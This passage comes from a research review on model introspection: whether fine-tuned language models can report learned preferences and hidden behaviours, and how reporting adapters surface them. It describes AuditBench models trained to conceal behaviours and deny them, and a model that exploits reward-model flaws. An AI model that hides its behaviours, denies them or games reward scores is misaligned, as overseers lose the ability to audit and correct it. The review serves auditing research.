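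If training on risky choices strengthens the link between play and self-reports, vectors that change play should affect self-reports more in the risk-trained copy than in the other two models, and description vectors should begin to affect play. If training only shifts the model along an existing link, the risk-trained copy should be riskier before steering, but the vectors should be as selective as before. The randomly trained copy would show how much any fine-tuning on gambles changes the effects of steering.

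The experimenter should also optimize a vector on the gambles in the untuned model and apply it to the card game. If the vector changed both the questionnaire answers and the number of cards, the untuned model would already have a broad link that the nine methods had missed. If it changed the answers to the gambles and questionnaires but not the number of cards, the link would be limited to verbal answers, and a risk-seeking self-report would be a poor predictor of how the model acts when the risk isn't spelled out.

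## How much of what it has learned can a model put into words, and does training it to report help?

A model only has to choose between two familiar descriptions to call itself risk-seeking. Asking it to report a set of arbitrary preferences is a harder test of whether training on choices can change its answers about itself, because such a set has no familiar description.

### Five random weights for each character

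Plunkett and colleagues ran this test in May 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. As in Atkinson and colleagues' later version, each character had five random weights from −100 to 100 and picked the option with the higher score:

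score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and floor area a weight of 20, he will accept a somewhat smaller condo to get a lower ceiling. The training set contained 50 choices for each character but not the weights. Each choice shows only which of two scores was higher, so a model could learn the weights only by combining many examples, as in the coin and parity tasks.

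The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually applying (the learned weights). In separate conversations, they told the models to imagine making such a decision and to state how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating the decision. Finally, they trained the models to report their weights, using correct answers for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations.

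| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the characters' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports with the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports with the learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures in the last row are close to the best that researchers have measured in people, about 0.80.

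A stock self-description can't explain the third row. The weights are random, so Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm that common sense doesn't help predict the weights. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

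However, the correlations don't require the models to know how large the weights are. Suppose a model reports only whether each weight is positive or negative, always giving the same size. If the learned weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that gets a share p of the signs right has an expected correlation of

r ≈ 0.87 × (2p − 1)

A model could reach a correlation of 0.54 by getting only about 81% of the signs right, and 0.74 by getting about 93% right, so it would need to know only yes-or-no facts such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings." To find out whether the models know more than this, one could take the attributes with the right sign and check whether the reported sizes match the learned ones.

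### Could parallel learning produce these reports?

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the model, as a side effect, to report the weights without examining its own decisions. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that the model might be retrieving stored facts about its preferences.

The gradient argument implies that training on choices could strengthen a stored fact about Macbeth only if that fact helped the model predict his choices. A defender of parallel learning can still argue that the model first learned rough facts about each character and later developed a more precise way of choosing that no longer used them. The calculation with signs makes this defense more plausible, because rough facts would be enough to produce the observed correlations.

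The defense is still harder to maintain here than for risk. Each fact could use an ordinary phrase, but training would have to put together up to 500 separate facts.

An experimenter could test the defense by training the model on new choices in which only Macbeth's weight for ceiling height has changed. If the model's choices changed but it still reported the old weight, the report would be cached knowledge. The other four weights would be controls, since they should stay the same in both the choices and the reports.

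This task also resembles the one with hidden cities, because a character's name, such as "Macbeth", appears in both the training examples and the question, as "City 50337" did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can put learned preferences into words than that they can identify which preferences are their own.

### Running through the answer first

A model might also produce a correct self-report by working out internally how it would respond and then describing that response. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, call this self-simulation. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether an answer favored wealth. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. After both models were trained on the same facts about Llama 3.1 70B, Llama predicted its own answers 17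 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them.

Self-simulation doesn't fit either of the two explanations exactly. The report depends on the process that produces the behavior, so removing the behavior would change the report, as under full sharing. But the report and the behavior have no separate common cause, because the report comes from the simulated behavior itself. A model could use self-simulation to answer "Would you take this gamble?" It is a less likely source of the reports about Macbeth, since one simulated choice shows only which condo he would take, and estimating five weights would require many choices. Binder and colleagues also found that their models had trouble with tasks involving long outputs, such as writing a story.

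Some correct self-predictions need neither simulation nor self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to give arbitrary first or second words in response to 500 questions. The model could then predict these words when asked, although its training included no such self-prediction questions. The study attributes this to a learned association between prompts and words. The correct prediction was the word the model had been trained to produce, so the training could have made it more probable directly. The reports about Macbeth are better evidence because the model reported lists of numbers after being trained only to choose between two options.

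### What ordinary models know about their own behavior

Models without special fine-tuning do much worse. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, their self-predictions had a correlation of only +0.04 with their behavior, no better than predictions based on general knowledge about AI systems. In one of the study's nine evaluations, a model answers questions in various school subjects, and the user then disputes its correct answers. The model has to predict, for each subject, how often it will give in. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions can't show where it gives in most often. The average rate at which other models gave in predicted its behavior better, with a correlation of +0.37.

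Giving models more information didn't reveal any special self-knowledge. When models saw records of their own past behavior, their predictions correlated at +0.19 with their actual behavior, but an outside model that read the same records reached +0.28. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior.

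These findings are less relevant to newly trained behaviors, partly because the correlation measures whether a model can identify the situations in which it behaves a certain way more often, not how often it does so overall. A model could correctly report that training had made it more likely to give in without identifying the subjects on which this happens. The report "I am risk-seeking" also describes an overall tendency.

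When two copies of a model are trained in opposite ways and their self-reports differ, general beliefs about AI systems also can't explain the difference, because both copies started with the same beliefs.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize a third reason. A single run through a model's layers may not represent how often the model gives in across many situations, because that rate results from many different computations. The model would then have no representation of the rate to draw on when asked about it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' adapters added nearly the same vector to the activations on every prompt, including questions about the model itself. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore make a disposition easy to report because it changes the model uniformly. If so, a disposition learned from varied examples should be harder to report, even if it affects behavior just as strongly.

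### Training a model on facts about itself

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models had to predict how biased they were toward answering "yes". On new categories of questions, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other three models improved too. But the training also changed how the models answered, so the records no longer described them exactly. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

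They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on single responses. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its next answer from 45.8% to 73.6%, but it hardly improved the model's self-reports about its general tendencies, where the average correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19.

Plunkett and colleagues found more transfer. After being trained to report the random weights, the models also became better at reporting the weights they used for 100 characters that had not appeared in the fine-tuning. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. However, the models' choices for these characters reflected ordinary assumptions about what people want, so the models could have guessed many of the weights from common sense. The training may have taught them to express those assumptions on the right scale. Asking a different model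 to guess the weights would test this. If it did equally well, the improvement wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

### One reporting adapter for many models

The experiments above trained each model to report on itself. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single adapter that makes many different models describe what they have learned. Most fine-tuned models in the study seldom described their behavior without help, and Agarwal's recipe models got worse at it.

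The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one original model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy a known behavior. For example, one copy plays down fire risks, and another makes mistakes only when someone asks it to correct spelling. To create the training data for most of these copies, the researchers instructed the original model to behave in the desired way and collected its answers. They then fine-tuned a copy on the answers without the instruction.

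They also wrote a first-person description of each behavior. The reporting adapter learned to make each copy give its own description in reply to general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behavior, and A the reporting adapter, the training minimizes

average of −log p(description i | question, M + Δᵢ + A)

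Only the adapter, A, changes during this training. All the copies get the same kinds of general questions, so the question usually doesn't reveal the right answer, and the adapter has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ to do well. A second stage used copies that the researchers had held back. Another model graded the adapter's reports on these copies, and the training made accurate reports more probable than inaccurate ones.

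The researchers tested the method on new behaviors from the same broad categories, using three sizes of Qwen3. Without the adapter, the models described their behavior correctly less than 10% of the time at every size. The adapter helped larger models much more, raising the rate to 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for the one with 14 billion.

A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were further trained not to admit them. The Llama adapter described the behavior correctly at least once for 50 of them. One correct answer among many is a lenient standard, but it shows that training a model to deny a behavior usually leaves some of the information needed to report it. This fits the idea that a model's habit of self-presentation can keep a disposition out of its ordinary self-reports.

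Another test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. With the adapter, the test model reported 16 of 52 such habits, up from two without it. It never stated their common purpose, which was to get high scores. The adapter may have found separate traces of the habits but not what they had in common.

### Behaviors that were there from the start

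The adapter was less successful with behaviors that the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues made copies of two AuditBench models, gave the copies additional behaviors, and trained an adapter to report only the additions. The adapter then described the original hidden behavior in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other. When they added the same behaviors after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

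The adapter's training may explain the difference. Every copy has the original model's behaviors, but these are never the correct answer during training, so the training favors reporting what makes each copy different. The rates were still higher than without an adapter, when they were zero. The adapter had apparently learned something more general than how to detect changes, though two behaviors are too few to say how general.

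### What a very small adapter reveals

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the models already had. Their best evidence comes from making the adapter much smaller. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter.

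The fixed vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the information that one copy plays down fire risks and another makes spelling mistakes. That information has to come from the copies, and the original model's circuits have to turn it into words. The vector may just switch the model into a state in which it describes its habits instead of giving its usual account of itself.

Guessing could produce part of the increase. The vector might make every copy name a typical behavior from the adapter's training data, and some of those guesses would be right. The grader also accepts a report that identifies only the general kind of behavior. Scoring each copy's report against the behaviors of other copies, as Treutlein and colleagues' shuffled-name baseline does with code names, would help show how much of the increase comes from guessing.

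The adapter may sometimes be guessing, because it often invents behaviors. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models with none of the trained behaviors, it tended to report behaviors from its own training data. That data also affected what it could find, since including harmless copies reduced the rate at which it described harmful AuditBench behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%.

### An adapter built for one model

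In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the general adapter on eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. They compared it with adapters they trained separately for each copy. Their method requires the copy's fine-tuning data, but not a collection of other models with known behaviors.

The method first runs the copy on prompts from its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and takes the difference between the average activations as a direction for the behavior. It then trains an adapter on general questions about the model. The training aims to keep the answers fluent, keep the activations partly aligned with the behavior direction, and make the model describe the behavior rather than perform it. Without the last goal, a copy that has learned to switch to French may answer in French and not mention the habit.

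That side effect is some evidence for a shared variable, because the same direction can make the model either perform the behavior or describe it, depending on what else the training encourages. A random direction produced no correct reports.

The researchers asked each copy 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was correct. The table gives averages over all eight copies.

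| Measure | General adapter | Task-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report | 39% | 66% |
| Copies with a success rate below 10% | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Answers that describe an invented behavior | 59% | 29% |

The general adapter's failures were hard to predict. It succeeded on every question for a copy that inserts French phrases into English answers, but on none for a copy that switches to French entirely. For the second copy, at least 99% of the adapter's answers described behaviors the copy didn't have. Human raters also found more invented behaviors with the general adapter than with the task-specific one, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many.

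The general adapter's success also depended on how a copy learned its behavior. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the French-phrases behavior from the same training examples but with a larger adapter and stronger scaling, the general adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. The general adapter must therefore respond partly to how fine-tuning stores a behavior, as well as to the behavior itself.

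A task-specific adapter could repeat what is in the fine-tuning data without detecting anything the model has learned. To check this, the researchers built adapters for five stages in the training of the copy that switches to French. At the two stages where the copy had barely learned to switch, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. Once it switched reliably, more than half did. The fine-tuning data were the same at every stage, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

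### A readable trace and a variable the model reports from

These adapters show that fine-tuning leaves a lasting difference in the model from which a trained reader can often identify the behavior. The shared-latent explanation also requires the model's own report, made without a trained reader, to depend on the same variable as the behavior.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that a model's activations can contain information long before the model can report it. They gave a model nine sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations. Early in the pre-training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe had improved only to 99.1%, but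 the model had reached 89.6%.

Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A readable trace may therefore be a side effect of how activations pass through a network. The task involves locating an artificial disturbance, so its results don't measure how well models can report learned behaviors, but the same distinction applies.

Training a model to report can close this gap without revealing what the model used before. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models fine-tuned to explain their own internal features did so better than other models could, including more capable ones. Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage therefore doesn't show that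 the model used those features to describe itself before the training.

A model trained to report may also rely on the wrong information. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models to report the activation of a single neuron while reading a text. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new one, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed the problem.

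An introspection adapter could have the same weakness. Fine-tuning a copy of a model to understate the danger of fire leaves traces of both the topic and the tendency to mislead people about it. An adapter could name the behavior from the topic alone, especially if many copies in its training data give harmful advice about some subject. Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove such cues, for example by mixing ordinary conversations into some of the training sets. Tang and colleagues' results suggest a stricter test, which would remove the direction that drives the harmful advice, leave the rest of the fine-tuning in place, and check whether the adapter still reports the behavior.

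Testing whether spontaneous reports use the same trace requires a model that reports its behavior without help, such as one of the risk-trained copies of Gemma. An experimenter could find the directions that a reporting adapter's answers depend on, remove the adapter, and delete those directions from the model. If the model then stopped both gambling and calling itself risk-seeking, but still answered other questions normally, the adapter would have been reading the shared variable. If the model still called itself risk-seeking, that report would have another source.

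Weckauff and colleagues' legal and security copies are the opposite case because they give harmful answers but identify with the well-behaved system. If an adapter trained on other copies of the same Qwen model made them describe their harmful behavior accurately, that would suggest they contain the information but don't use it in their ordinary self-descriptions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the general adapter also misses behaviors that a task-specific one can find.
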